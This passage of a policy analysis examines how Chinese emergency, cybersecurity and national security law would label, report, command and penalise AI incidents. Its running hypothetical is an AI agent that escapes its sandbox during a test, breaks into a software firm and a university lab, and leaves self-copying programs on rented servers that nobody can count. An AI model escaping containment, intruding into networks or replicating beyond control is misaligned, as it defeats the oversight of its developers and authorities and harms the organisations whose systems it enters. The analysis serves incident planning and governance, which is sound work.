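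For this reason, contact between governments may matter more than the category. Ifeng reports that Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed at their September 2026 summit to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round of the dialogue due in November. A quick message that an intrusion came from a failed test could keep officials from treating it as an attack. This would work only if the developer noticed the escape and told its own government quickly, but Australia heard from OpenAI only months later.

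The runaway case could also cross the border in the other direction, for example if one of the two organisations were in Singapore. Article 104 of the Emergency Response Law covers events outside China that cause deaths, injuries or property losses to Chinese citizens or organisations. Under it, the Foreign Ministry works with other departments on the response. The article does not cover harm that a Chinese agent does to foreigners abroad. Article 14 provides in general terms for cooperation with foreign governments. An official could still call the event foreign-related because of its diplomatic consequences, although the servers, the victim and most of the evidence would be beyond China's reach.

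### When markets or public order are shaken

The financial entry covers a case that the cyber rules miss, in which an office AI agent makes ruinous trades with valid credentials. If the trades set off market-wide selling, the event is a financial incident regardless of who or what placed the orders. Investigators would not need to show that anyone intended the crash.

However, the loss would have to spread. It is hard to see how a single firm losing its own money would affect "market or social stability". The plan gives no threshold figure because section 1.3 leaves the grading of social security incidents to separate rules.

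The widest entry is "other" events that affect social stability, and officials may be tempted to use it when a runaway agent fits nowhere else. It could apply if the programs the agent left behind interrupted payments or hospital bookings in several cities and people panicked. The runaway case falls short because it affects only two modest organisations and the public is unaware of it. Officials should also be careful about treating public alarm as the test, because the same intrusion would then change from a cyber incident to a social security incident once news of it reached social media.

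The capability case could enter the category if somebody leaked the test result and customers rushed to withdraw their savings, fearing that the model could empty bank accounts. The run on the banks would be a financial incident, but the dangerous ability itself would remain a hidden danger.

### The separate national security track

The National People's Congress Standing Committee passed a separate statute on national security in July 2015, which DigiChina translated into English as *National Security Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2015). Article 2 defines national security as a condition in which state power, sovereignty, the people's welfare, sustainable development and other major interests are relatively free from danger and from internal or external threats. This is far broader than the definition of an emergency. It does not require a sudden event, harm or a culprit, so a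 dangerous model on a company's server could count as a national security matter without anyone having to settle what "may cause" means in the definition of an emergency.

Under Article 63 of that law, a crisis response requires a major event that endangers national security, so fitting the definition is not enough. When such an event occurs, central departments and the localities concerned activate emergency plans and take control measures, as arranged by the Party's central national security leadership. Officials do not have to choose one of the four categories first. The runaway case would reach this level if the agent had entered a power grid or a military supplier, but it probably does not, because its victims are a software firm and a university laboratory.

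Chen Yixin, whose ministry runs China's civilian intelligence service, made the fullest recent case for viewing AI this way. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) summarises his article in the CAC's magazine, published on 13 September. Chen called for an AI security supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warnings, stronger security reviews, closer coordination between departments, and faster legislation on AI research, development, use and oversight.

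Chen listed six risks: threats to political security, more powerful cyberattacks, espionage and data leaks, foreign monopolies on technology, disruption of social governance, and changes in warfare. On cyberattacks, Chen cited two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new stage in hacking that threatens China's critical infrastructure. Martin points out that Chen did not claim anyone had used either model against China.

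Loss of control is not one of the six risks. Most of them involve a hostile person or government using AI, and so did most of the threats in an article that Chen wrote for the Party journal Qiushi in April. Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) lists those threats as foreign-backed subversion, coercion by great powers, separatism, terrorism, espionage and technological rivalry. A day after Chen's September article, the CAC released TC260's Framework 3.0, which includes loss of control as a core risk. Both documents came out through the same regulator, but they prepare officials to look for different things when they find an unfamiliar program on a server.

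The difference has already led officials to describe the agent OpenClaw in two ways, both accurate. The industry ministry had treated it as a software security problem. Chen's article discusses it, under its nickname "lobster", in the paragraph on espionage and leaks, because outsiders could take over users' devices and obtain sensitive information.

Officials would have good reasons to prefer the national security track in some cases. An automated attack on the power grid might come from a foreign intelligence service or from a foreign company's failed test, and officials would have to act before they knew which. They might also want to keep a vulnerability secret until operators had repaired it. In the capability case, secrecy would avoid the public listing that applies to registered sources of danger.

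The main drawback is that fewer people would learn what had happened. An event labelled an ordinary social security incident already gets no coloured public warnings, but the general rules on informing the public after an emergency still apply to it. Under the National Plan, officials normally hold the first press conference within 24 hours of a major emergency, and publish the findings of inquiries into the most serious ones as the rules allow. Article 67 of the National Security Law also provides for informing the public about a crisis through a unified release, but sets no deadline. The State Secrets Law lets officials classify secret matters in national security work and in criminal investigations.

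Secrecy would be especially harmful in the runaway case, because the agent's surviving programs run on models that other firms host. Those firms need to know what the programs look like, how they spread and which accounts they use. The authorities could meet much of this need by sending technical warnings to hosting companies while keeping the rest of the investigation secret. But small firms and foreign hosts would be the easiest to miss, and a single missed host could keep the agent running.

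Classifying a loss-of-control event as a security matter could also discourage companies from reporting it. In November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, said that AI developers and operators should actively disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to Ifeng. A company whose sandbox has failed has less reason to disclose the failure if it expects the Ministry of State Security to investigate.

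## Who takes charge, and who must report, under each label?

Section 2.1 of the National Plan names a lead department, the central body that coordinates the response, for most kinds of emergency. The department depends on the type of event as well as its category.

| Type of event | Lead department | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, network data security and information security incidents | CAC | Accidents and disasters |
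| Work-safety accidents | MEM | Accidents and disasters |
| Environmental incidents | Ministry of Ecology and Environment | Accidents and disasters |
| Natural disasters | MEM | Natural disasters |
| Health emergencies | National Health Commission | Public health events |
| Major social security incidents | Ministry of Public Security (MPS) | Social security incidents |

The second category alone has three lead departments, so classifying a runaway agent as an "accident" does not determine which one leads. The CAC leads on cyber incidents, for example, and the MEM on work-safety accidents.

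None of the rows fits the capability case. The CAC regulates AI and is the obvious body to tell about a worrying test result, but section 2.1 puts it in charge of incidents, and a test result is not an incident.

Lead departments coordinate and guide the work, which they share with others. The NPC Standing Committee's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2025)* (2025) makes the CAC responsible for overall planning and coordination, while the telecommunications and police authorities act within their own remits. If officials in the runaway case focused on the files copied from the software firm, they might classify it as a data security incident. The industry ministry's trial plan for such incidents in industry and information technology gives the ministry's own leading group unified leadership, under a national coordination mechanism for data security.

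The police have a role in cyber incidents even when these aren't labelled public security incidents. DigiChina's *Translation* (2020) describes a "core tension" in Chinese network regulation. When the Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017, the MPS had already run its own scheme for about a decade, ranking networks by sensitivity and setting stricter rules for the more sensitive ones. The CAC's system developed alongside it, which helps explain why some companies have to report the same intrusion to two authorities.

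### Local command and its exception

Local government normally runs the response, whichever department leads. Article 17 of the Emergency Response Law makes the county government responsible for emergencies in its area. The county must act at once to contain the event and report it to the next level up. Under the National Plan, officials' initial judgement of the event's grade determines which level of government takes command. The province commands for the top two grades, the city for the third and the county for the lowest.

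This works for a factory fire, which happens in one place. In the runaway case, the developer may be in one province, the two organisations in two others, and the surviving programs could be running on rented machines anywhere. When an event crosses boundaries, Article 18 makes the governments' common superior responsible, or their respective superiors jointly. For an event in several provinces, the common superior is the central government, which is unlikely to want to manage an incident involving two hacked servers. The National Plan also allows the regions concerned to respond jointly, which seems more likely.

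The exception in Article 17 applies where a law or an administrative regulation puts a State Council department in charge of the response, as with nuclear accidents. Local governments then only cooperate and give support. Cyber incidents probably don't meet this condition. Neither the National Plan nor the CAC's reporting measures are a law or an administrative regulation. The Cybersecurity Law is a law, but it gives the CAC the power to coordinate cybersecurity work, which is weaker than the power to take over an emergency response from a county.

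The county keeps formal responsibility for the event but may know little about it, because companies report cyber incidents to the provincial CAC instead.

Article 17 suits a loss of control in one respect. A county that cannot remove or effectively control the serious social harm an emergency causes must promptly report this, and the higher government takes over. The test is whether the authorities can contain the event, which is not a criterion in the grading scales for cyber incidents and work-safety accidents. A county whose staff understood that the programs were running in other provinces would have good grounds to pass the case to the higher government on the first day.

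### A report on the cyber route

Suppose the agent leaves its sandbox at midnight and the developer notices at 5 a.m. At 9 a.m. an administrator at the software firm finds strange programs on its servers. The deadlines in the table come from the CAC's published answers on the 2025 reporting measures and apply only to incidents of the third grade ("relatively significant") or above.

| Who runs the affected network | First report | Onward report for the top two grades |
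|---|---|---|
| Operators of critical information infrastructure | Within 1 hour, to the department that protects that sector and to the police | Within half an hour, to the national CAC and the MPS |
| Central Party and government departments and the bodies directly under them | Within 2 hours, to the department's own cyberspace office | Within 1 hour, to the national CAC |
| Everyone else | Within 4 hours, to the provincial CAC | Within 1 hour, to the national CAC |

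If the software firm runs hospital bookings for a large city and the failure reaches the third grade, the firm must tell the provincial CAC by 1 p.m. It can call the 12387 hotline or report through a website, a WeChat account, a mini-program, email or fax. The provincial office has no fixed duty to report a third-grade incident to Beijing, since the one-hour deadline for doing so covers only the top two grades.

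Industry rules can shorten the time further. Han Kun notes that financial firms may have only one hour. It contrasts the four-hour limit with the 72 hours that European data protection law allows for a data leak. The firm advises companies to work out in advance how they will count lost records and measure losses, because a company can easily pass the thresholds of 1 million personal records or 5 million yuan in damage. An administrator who has just found an unknown program would struggle to estimate either figure within four hours.

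Under Article 4 of the measures, in China Law Library's translation, each operator grades its own incident. An agent that did slight damage to fifty organisations could therefore cause fifty "general" incidents, and none of the fifty organisations would have to tell the CAC. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) points out that rules for particular sectors may still require reports of incidents below the threshold, so the reporting gap is smaller in heavily regulated industries.

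It is less clear whether the developer must report. The measures apply to anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one, which includes the developer. But they require a report when an incident happens to an operator, and here the damage is on other people's servers. A cautious lawyer would advise the developer to report anyway. An operator that took reasonable precautions, followed its emergency plan, limited the harm and reported on time may receive a lighter penalty or none, while one whose delay or concealment leads to serious harm receives a heavier one.

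This matters because the developer has known since 5 a.m. that an agent was loose, while the software firm, which does have a duty to report, knows only that somebody has broken in. Operators must require their security and maintenance contractors, by contract, to tell them about incidents, but no comparable requirement covers a victim and a developer it doesn't know.

Finally, the operator must submit a full review of causes, harm, responsibility and lessons within 30 days of resolving the incident. The software firm can easily tell when its incident is resolved, since it can clean its servers. If the developer had to file a review, its 30 days might never begin, because it cannot tell when the last copy of its agent has stopped.

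### The same event as an accident

Under the work-safety label, the head of the company must report an accident to the county work-safety authority within one hour of hearing about it from staff, according to the work-safety regulator's 2009 reporting rules. Local emergency management bureaus now do the county authority's job. For an accident of the third grade or above, the company must also tell the provincial authority within one hour, and for the top two grades it may also report directly to the national authority. The authority that receives the report passes it upward and notifies the police at its own level in writing.

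If officials accepted that the developer's security exercise was a production activity, the developer's chief executive would have to call the county by about 6 a.m., seven hours before the software firm's deadline on the cyber route. The work-safety rules also set no minimum severity for reporting, so the head of a company must report even a "general" accident.

The developer's duty to report would depend on what it knew, however. At 5 a.m. it might have seen only unexplained traffic leaving its network, and the State Council's 2007 regulations do not apply without casualties or direct loss. The county office would also be poorly suited to handle the report, since its staff deal with machinery, chemicals and building sites.

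### The same event as a crime

The software firm would be more likely than the developer to go to the police. According to Han Kun, an older regulation on protecting computer systems requires illegal intrusions to be reported within 24 hours, so the firm would have until 9 a.m. the next day. The developer might not think the rule applied to it, because it knows that no person ordered the break-in.

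If the police treated the case as a social security incident, officials would have to report it to higher authorities under Article 69 of the Emergency Response Law, using a direct online system where they have one. The developer would also have to report it under Article 78 if the incident arose from the developer's own problems or involved its staff. Both articles refer to other provisions for the details, and neither sets a deadline in hours.

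Article 78 would apply to the developer if a rogue employee had released the agent. If no employee had, it could still apply if the developer's failed test counted as one of its "own problems", though the drafters seem to have had labour disputes and protests in mind.

### Duties that do not depend on the label

Article 78 of the Emergency Response Law fills part of the gap left by these routes. It requires an organisation that has suffered an accident or disaster, whatever its grade, to contain it and report to the county government at the same time. If the runaway case counts as an emergency, the software firm must report it to the county even when its losses are too small to require a report to the CAC.

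Article 60 requires every organisation, including the developer, to report an abnormal situation immediately. The report can go to the local government, the relevant department or a designated professional body. The developer doesn't have to choose the right one, because a body that receives a report outside its remit must pass it on at once. The Cybersecurity Law has a similar rule for reports of activities that endanger networks. Under the National Plan, people can also report an emergency by calling 110, the police emergency number.

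The penalties for breaching these duties are weak. Article 95 provides for disciplining officials who delay, falsify or conceal reports with harmful results, but Article 96 does not list failure to report among the grounds for fining a company. A developer that did not report while the harm spread could still face compensation claims under Article 100, which makes organisations liable for damage if they cause or worsen an emergency by breaking the law.

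Once an official receives a report, local governments pass it to the government above them under Article 61, while departments pass it to the department above and inform their counterparts at the same level. The 2024 revision also banned instructing others to delay, falsify or conceal reports. Changhao lists this ban and the direct online systems among the revision's changes to the flow of information.

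The National Plan requires local authorities to report a potentially major emergency at once, whatever its grade. This rule suits the runaway case better than any of the hourly deadlines. An official would have enough reason to report upward if they knew that the agent could copy itself, that nobody could count the copies and that one of the victims handled hospital bookings.

Under the plan, a report should include how the event is likely to develop, which helps. But a county official who reads "malicious program found on two servers, one service offline" has no reason to foresee a major emergency. Only the developer can supply the missing facts, and its clearest duty is the general one in Article 60.

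### Telling the public

The general rules on informing the public are the same for every category. Local authorities must promptly publish brief information, followed by initial findings and the measures they have taken. For a major event that causes heavy casualties or has a large effect on society, the province or the central department leading the response makes the announcement. That department would be the CAC under a cyber label and the MPS under a public security label. If the central leadership sets up a national command body, that body or the Party's propaganda department organises the announcement.

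Under a cyber label, companies also have a duty to notify people. Han Kun explains that a business that has leaked personal information must tell those affected, unless it has taken effective measures that removed the risk. The software firm could hardly claim this exemption while copies of its files might be on machines that nobody has found.

The first public account could easily be wrong. If the firm's customers hear of a hacking attack and the developer says nothing, the authorities will probably repeat that account. Article 7 requires them to correct false or incomplete information that could disturb social stability or economic order, but they would first have to learn that an AI that escaped from a test was responsible.

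### Do the labels matter if the centre decides?

There is a reasonable case that the labels do not matter. Under section 2.1 of the National Plan, the Party's Central Committee and the State Council make the decisions on particularly major emergencies. They can set up a national command body with members from the Party, government, military and the provinces concerned, and the CAC, the MPS and the MEM could all have seats on it. If an agent shut down a region's electricity, China's leaders would hear about it within minutes and would not wait for anyone to pick a category.

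The runaway case, by contrast, starts with a few strange programs on two organisations' servers. At that stage, the label determines which office receives the report, how soon, and which scale its staff use to grade the event. Suppose the first estimate of direct losses is 6 million yuan.

- As a cyber incident this is "relatively significant". The city government commands, and the provincial CAC must hear within four hours.
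- As a work-safety accident it is "general". The county government commands, and its work-safety staff must hear within one hour.
- As a suspected crime it goes to the local police within 24 hours. Its grade as a social security incident would depend on separate rules.

With losses of 4 million yuan, the CAC's measures would require no report at all.

The duty to pass on misdirected reports reduces the damage a wrong label can do, but officials can pass on a report only if they realize it belongs elsewhere. A work-safety officer who reads about ruined equipment and no injuries would see an ordinary small accident, and a police officer would see an ordinary hacking complaint, so neither would have much reason to call the CAC.

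The central leadership can also step in only once someone tells it that a decision is needed. A fire that a county underestimates soon becomes visible from the next county, but an AI agent's programs can multiply on rented servers for days while every office that received a report considers its part closed.

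## What can the authorities do under each label?

In the runaway case, officials would mostly give orders to companies that have done nothing wrong. The agent's surviving programs depend on an open-weight model that other firms host for ordinary customers. Officials would want those firms to stop the programs, disconnect some machines and hand over records, and they would need the legal power to compel any firm that refused.

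The Emergency Response Law has two lists of measures that the authorities can take once an emergency has happened. Article 73 covers natural disasters, accidents and public health events, so it would apply to a runaway agent classified as a cyber incident or a work-safety accident. Article 74 covers social security incidents. Neither list mentions software. Article 73 suits a runaway agent better in most ways, but Article 74 is clearer on electricity, and the authorities are clearly allowed to restrict a whole region's network traffic only under the social security label.

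### The two lists of measures

| What a responder might want | Accident or cyber incident (Article 73) | Social security incident (Article 74) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a model that a firm is hosting | A halt to business activities that may spread the harm | Control of equipment and facilities in a specific area |
| Switch off or isolate machines | A ban or limit on using equipment | Control of equipment and facilities in a specific area |
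| Cut electricity to a data centre | No express power; closing the site comes closest | Control of the electricity supply in a specific area |
| Restrict a region's network traffic | No express power | No express power here, but Article 60 of the Cybersecurity Law covers major incidents |
| Obtain logs and model files | Article 83, for every category | Article 83, for every category |
| Commandeer computing power | Articles 12 and 76, for every category | Articles 12 and 76, for every category |
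| Call in specialists | A requirement that people with particular expertise help | No express power |
| Take other steps | Measures necessary to prevent knock-on events | Other measures that laws, administrative regulations or the State Council provide for |

Under Article 73, the government in charge can halt business activities that may spread the harm. This includes selling access to the open-weight model if the agent's programs use it. Article 74 lets officials control equipment and facilities only within a specific area, which works for a data centre in one district but poorly for a model hosted by firms in thirty cities.

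The accident list ends with an open clause for measures that prevent knock-on events, while the social security list ends with one for measures that other rules permit. Officials might want every hosting firm in a city to run a program that searches for the agent's code. Under the accident label, they could justify this as preventing knock-on events, without any further legal basis. Under the social security label, they would have to find another rule that permits it. A lawyer might object that a knock-on event is something like a landslide after an earthquake, not the same agent appearing on another server. In that case the spread would be part of the original event, and officials could rely on Article 73's requirement that the government quickly bring the source of danger under control.

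In every category, Article 10 requires measures to match the nature, degree and scope of the harm that the emergency *may* cause, and officials must choose the option that best protects people's rights. The severity grades are based on losses so far, but the word "may" in Article 10 allows officials to consider what the surviving programs could still do.

Under Article 10, officials should also prefer narrow orders. If a hosting firm can identify the agent's requests, officials should order it to block only the accounts sending them. If the firm cannot, officials could probably justify suspending the whole model for a day, unless hospitals or payment systems depend on it.

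Article 74's apparent main advantage, control over electricity, adds little in practice. Data centres have batteries and usually diesel generators, so cutting the mains would not necessarily switch one off. Officials could also restrict fuel under Article 74, but cutting all power would wipe the machines' working memory, which may hold the best evidence of what the agent was doing. A program saved on disk could also start again when the power returned. Under Article 73, officials can ban the use of equipment and close the site, which in effect means ordering the operator to shut down properly. Control of electricity and fuel would matter mainly if the operator refused or could not be reached.

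### Restricting a region's network

Under Article 60 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, the State Council can decide on or approve temporary measures in specified regions, such as limits on network communications. The amendments took effect on 1 January 2026.

The translations differ on when the measures are allowed. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), from a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, allows them for safeguarding national security and public order "or" for addressing major social security incidents. myctrl.tools' *Article 58*, an English version of the 2016 wording, has "and" instead. The Chinese sentence joins the two purposes with only a comma, so the translators had to choose a conjunction.

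Officials who have labelled the event an accident or a cyber incident can use Article 60 if "or" is the right reading and the State Council accepts that national security and public order are at stake, but not if "and" is right. Either way, the only kind of emergency the clause mentions is a major social security incident. The clause dates from 2016, before the National Plan listed cyber incidents among accidents. That listing may have made Article 60 harder to use for cyber incidents, even though the article's purpose has not changed.

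If the event is labelled an accident, officials could try to fill the gap with Article 73 of the Emergency Response Law, which lets them limit the use of equipment, including routers. Together with the open-ended clause on knock-on events, this could reasonably support disconnecting one data centre or one company's network. It is a weak basis for disconnecting a whole region, because the legislature reserved that decision for the State Council, and a county should not be able to use a general phrase to bypass that rule.

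Two other provisions operate at the top of the system:

- Under Article 75, if an emergency of any category seriously disrupts the national economy, the State Council or a department it authorises may take necessary control measures. An agent that stopped payments across the country would qualify.
- Under Article 103, the Standing Committee or the State Council can declare a state of emergency if a particularly major event threatens the country and ordinary measures cannot control it.

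The runaway case is far below both thresholds, and a regional restriction would work poorly against it anyway. The surviving programs could be in any province, so cutting off one region would leave the copies elsewhere running while disconnecting hospitals, shops and the engineers removing the programs. The power would make more sense if the copies were all in one cluster of data centres, or if an agent had got into a single city's traffic controls.

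### Orders to individual network operators

Responders mostly need narrower powers, which the Cybersecurity Law provides without requiring an emergency. When a cyber incident occurs, Article 57 calls for the authorities to investigate and to order network operators to remove hidden dangers and stop the harm from growing. Network operators include the two victims, the developer, and the firms hosting the model. Because Article 57 has no severity threshold, the authorities could use it on the first day, before anyone had decided whether two hacked servers amounted to serious social harm.

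Article 58 allows provincial or national departments to summon the head of an operator whose network has suffered an incident or poses a relatively significant security risk. The operator must then make the changes the department requires. Officials could try this in the capability case because the article covers risks as well as incidents. They would have to accept that a model able to attack other networks makes its developer's own network a risk.

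Article 56 could help there too, because it lets provincial or national departments gather information, assess the likely harm and issue public warnings when the risk of cyber incidents rises. These measures are separate from the coloured warnings, so officials would not have to declare a warning period.

Once a cyber incident becomes an emergency, Article 59 still sends it to the Emergency Response Law, as the matching article did before the amendments. Article 59 covers emergencies in all four categories, although CSET's English translation could suggest otherwise because it renders 突发事件, the general term for an emergency, as "sudden public security incident". Since the National Plan lists cyber incidents among accidents, a runaway agent that reaches this stage under the cyber label comes under Article 73 of that law. The authorities gain the wider control measures in Article 73, and Article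 59 does not take away their powers under Article 57.

Neither the amended law's new article on AI nor the appendix on agents in TC260's non-binding Framework 3.0 gives the authorities new powers. The article is in the law's chapter on support and promotion, and according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, it creates no binding obligations for developers.

### Logs and model files

To find the remaining programs, investigators would need the developer's records of what the agent did, the code it left behind and the hosting firms' traffic logs. Article 83 of the Emergency Response Law lets governments at county level and above demand information needed for emergency handling and rescue, and organisations must provide it unless another law says otherwise. Officials may ask only for what their duties require and must keep it confidential. The article does not define "information",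 but model files would probably count.

Developers may struggle to meet the demand. Article 23 of the Cybersecurity Law requires operators to keep logs of network activity and security incidents for at least six months, but it does not mention the agent's instructions, its intermediate reasoning or the tools it used. Without those records, a developer might know little more than which addresses the agent contacted, and be unable to explain its behaviour.

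The agent in the runaway case runs on an open-weight model, so investigators could download the model themselves. The Straits Times reports that Chinese developers promote open-weight models partly by arguing that security teams can inspect, modify and deploy them for defence. With a closed model, officials would have to demand the weights and protect each copy they took, because the weights are valuable.

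In the capability case, Article 83 is a doubtful basis for such a demand because there is no emergency to handle. The authorities would have to rely on their general supervisory powers.

The label makes more difference to how officials can use the information:

- Police and state security agencies can require technical support from network operators under Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law, but only to investigate crimes or protect national security. If the police concluded that nobody was criminally responsible, they would lose the first of these grounds.
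- Information that the CAC and other departments obtain through their cybersecurity work is for cybersecurity purposes only, under Article 32. An official who wanted to use it in a work-safety inquiry would have to argue that the inquiry served the same purpose.
- Personal information that officials collect under the Emergency Response Law is for the response only. Article 85 requires them to destroy it afterwards, unless they need it as evidence or for an inquiry and have assessed whether keeping it is lawful, necessary and safe.

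The last rule could cause trouble with an AI system, because the logs may contain both customers' names and the only record of how the agent spread. Officials would have to decide early that they needed the logs for an inquiry.

A draft Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law, published by the Ministry of Public Security in January 2026, would make some of this easier. It would require hosting and cloud companies to detect and block malicious code, whoever wrote it, which is very close to what authorities would need in the runaway case. AI providers would have to detect and block users who misuse their services, such as by mass-producing malicious code, and report them to the police. Network operators would have to give police and state security agencies technical interfaces and help with decryption, and could be fined up to 5 million yuan in serious cases of refusal.

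The draft has no force unless the National People's Congress Standing Committee passes it. Human Rights Watch says it goes far beyond legitimate concerns about cybercrime and threatens human rights. The draft's duty on AI providers also would not cover a runaway AI, because it concerns what users do, and in that case no user did anything.

### Commandeering computing power

Officials might also need computers, for instance to search many firms' logs or to keep a hospital booking service running while engineers clean its servers. Article 12 allows governments at county level and above to requisition equipment, facilities, premises, vehicles and other property when they urgently need it to respond to an emergency. Article 76 repeats the power for those leading the response. Both articles apply to all four categories, so the label doesn't affect this power.

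Officials who requisition property must return it promptly and pay fair and reasonable compensation, and those who don't can face discipline. The December 2021 draft of the law would also have let governments permanently expropriate property as emergency supplies, according to the comparison of drafts in Wei (2024), *Emergency Response Law (Revision)*. The December 2023 draft removed expropriation and added the condition of urgent need, and the final law kept both changes.

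The National Plan, issued eight months after the law, still mentions expropriation, but only "according to law". An official would therefore need a different statute to take a company's servers permanently.

Servers fit Article 12 easily because they are equipment. Cloud computing is less straightforward because customers rent capacity on shared machines. Officials could requisition some of the machines, or use their power under Article 76 to require providers of public services, such as medical care and transport, to supply those services. Article 76 does not list cloud computing, but its list is open-ended. Requisition does not work for a model file because an official who hands back one copy still has another, so Article 83 is the better route.

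### Who has to obey

Emergency orders mostly apply locally. Article 78 requires organisations in the place where an emergency occurred to obey the government's orders, and Article 98 penalises organisations and people who disobey the government of the place where they are. An order from the software firm's county government would not bind a hosting firm in another province. A higher government could issue the order, but it would probably be quicker for the CAC to use its provincial offices and the Cybersecurity Law.

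A firm that disobeys an emergency order must first be told to comply and faces administrative penalties only if the consequences are serious. Under the Cybersecurity Law, an operator that fails to deal with an incident on its own network can be fined between 50,000 and 500,000 yuan if harm results.

The developer knows the agent better than anyone but has no right to enter other people's networks to delete it. Article 29 of the Cybersecurity Law prohibits illegal intrusion into those networks and has no exception for a company deleting its own program. The draft cybercrime law would also require permission from the network's operator or the authorities before anyone probed a network for weaknesses. The developer could give hosting firms a description of the agent and a tool to remove it, but it would need their consent or an official order to enter their systems itself.

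Officials would also find it hard to decide when to end the response. Article 72 requires the government to state how long it expects an emergency response to last, and Article 86 requires it to end the response and stop the emergency measures once it has controlled or removed the threat. Officials can see when a flood recedes, but they would not know how many AI programs were still running. They would have to choose between restrictions with no clear end and an announcement that might soon prove wrong. Article 86 allows necessary measures to continue after the response ends, to prevent secondary events, so officials could lift the restrictions and keep monitoring.

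### Who investigates

After the response, Article 87 requires the government that led it to assess the losses, and Article 92 requires it to establish what happened and why. It must then report to the government above it. For a particularly major emergency, the National Plan provides for an inquiry by a State Council team or a department authorised by the central leadership. The findings become the basis for compensation and for holding people responsible.

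The runaway case has a low grade, so the inquiry would probably fall to a city or county. Procedures would also differ by label. The police would look for an offender, while the work-safety and cyber rules could both leave a company to review itself. The software firm can explain how the intruder got in, but not why an agent left its sandbox. The developer may be able to explain that, but it may be in another province, under a government that isn't leading the response.

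Articles 87 and 92 also apply only once the response has ended, and by the time the last copy of the AI is gone, the six-month minimum for keeping logs might have expired. The investigation under Article 57 of the Cybersecurity Law can begin immediately, which is a good reason to use the cyber label first.

### Fines and their thresholds

Article 96 of the Emergency Response Law, with its closures and fines of 50,000 to 1 million yuan (about $147,000), has four grounds, and they don't all depend on the severity grade:

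- failing to take required precautions, if an emergency of the third grade or above follows;
- leaving a known hidden danger uncorrected, with the same condition;
- neglecting emergency supplies and equipment, if this leads to an emergency of the third grade or makes the harm of any emergency worse;
- failing to organise a prompt rescue after an emergency, with serious consequences.

The developer in the runaway case did not know about the gap in its sandbox, so the second ground does not apply. The first applies only if the company broke a rule about sandboxes, and TC260's guidance isn't binding. The fourth is the most realistic threat, because a developer that kept quiet for a week while its agent spread through other firms' servers could be fined whatever the event's grade.

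For grounds that require a grade, whether an event qualifies can depend on its label. A direct loss of 6 million yuan is enough under the cyber label but not under the work-safety label. For a social security incident, officials would have to look for a threshold in the separate grading rules.

If another law has a heavier penalty for the same conduct, that penalty applies. Three are relevant here.

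| Provision | Who might pay | Fine in yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 61 | An operator that neglects its security or incident duties | 50,000 to 500,000 if harm results; up to 2 million for severe consequences; up to 10 million for exceptionally severe ones |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 66 | An organisation that illegally intrudes into others' networks | 100,000 to 1 million |
| Work Safety Law, Article 114 | A company responsible for a work-safety accident | 300,000 to 1 million for the lowest grade |

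In the 2025 amendments, the National People's Congress Standing Committee raised the maximum fine for operators of critical infrastructure from 1 million to 10 million yuan. But Article 61 mainly punishes operators for failing to protect their own networks, so the software firm with weak passwords is easier to fine than the developer whose agent guessed them.

Article 66 would apply to the developer only if officials treated the agent's intrusion as the company's own act. The company could reply that nobody ordered the agent to do it. Under China's general law on administrative penalties, the company would not be punished if it proved it was not at fault, but that is hard to prove after leaving a gap in a sandbox. The work-safety fine is the most likely of the three to apply, because it covers even the lowest grade of accident, but officials would first have to accept a failed software test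 as a work-safety accident.

For a large AI company, any of these fines would matter less than an order to suspend business.

### Copies held abroad

No label gives the Chinese authorities control of a copy on a foreign server, and there could be a very large number of such copies. At a government press conference on 20 July 2026, officials said that Chinese open-source AI models had passed 10 billion downloads worldwide, according to the weekly bulletin of the National Engineering Research Center for Industrial Control System Information Security. This is not a count of working copies, because one user can download a model many times, but nobody could recall even a small fraction of the copies.

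The Cybersecurity Law applies to networks in China, and Article 77 covers foreign companies and individuals who endanger them. In severe cases, the police can freeze their assets. That might deter a foreign firm that knowingly lets an agent attack Chinese systems, but it does little against a firm that has no assets in China or doesn't know what its customers are running.

The authorities can also block traffic at the border. Article 52 covers information from abroad that Chinese law prohibits, and officials could stretch that category to include an agent's malicious programs. The draft cybercrime law would let the CAC block foreign providers that serve users in China and support cybercrime. The agent could still move to another foreign server with a new address, and blocking would not stop it from attacking computers in other countries.

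## What happens when an event fits several categories, and would a category for AI help?

A runaway agent that stays on two companies' servers would obviously be labelled a cyber incident. If it then reached a hospital and frightened bank customers, several labels would apply, and each would bring in a different department. The National Plan provides for joint command and rapid escalation in such cases, but it has no rule on which category takes priority.

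### What officials should do when categories overlap

Section 1.3 of the National Plan warns that emergencies of different kinds often overlap, may happen at the same time and may set off further emergencies. It says officials should analyse each case and coordinate the response, which allows them to use two categories at once. For example, a cyber incident and the bank run it causes can be two linked emergencies, each with its own plan and lead department. The section doesn't help resolve disagreements between those departments.

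Under section 3.3.3, when necessary, an existing national command body takes over, or the Party's Central Committee and the State Council approve a new one. Choosing an existing body largely decides the event's category, because under section 2.1 the central department for a field also does the coordinating work for that field's command body. The leadership could instead design a new body around the event, but it would first have to know that the event was serious enough to need one.

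Section 3.3.2 requires the authorities to raise the response level decisively for extreme events that are unlikely, high-risk and abnormal. The response level is separate from the severity grade, which depends mainly on harm and reach. Because the response level also depends on the nature of the event, officials could mount a large response to an AI agent that had so far done little harm. But the conditions for starting a national response are in the special and departmental plans, most of which deal with one kind of emergency, so officials still need at least a provisional category to know which plan to activate.

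A state of emergency under Article 103 of the Emergency Response Law is the step beyond all four categories.

### One agent, several labels in five days

The case below is invented, including all the numbers. An AI agent spreads through company servers, disrupts hospitals and sets off a financial panic before investigators find out where it came from.

| Time | What happens | Best label | Who leads |
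|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | Strange programs appear at 12 companies in two provinces; each company loses 700,000 yuan | 12 cyber incidents of the lowest grade | Each company's county government |
| Tuesday, 3 a.m. | The programs reach a hospital group; 150,000 people lose access to appointments and test results | Cyber incident of the third grade | The city government, with the CAC coordinating |
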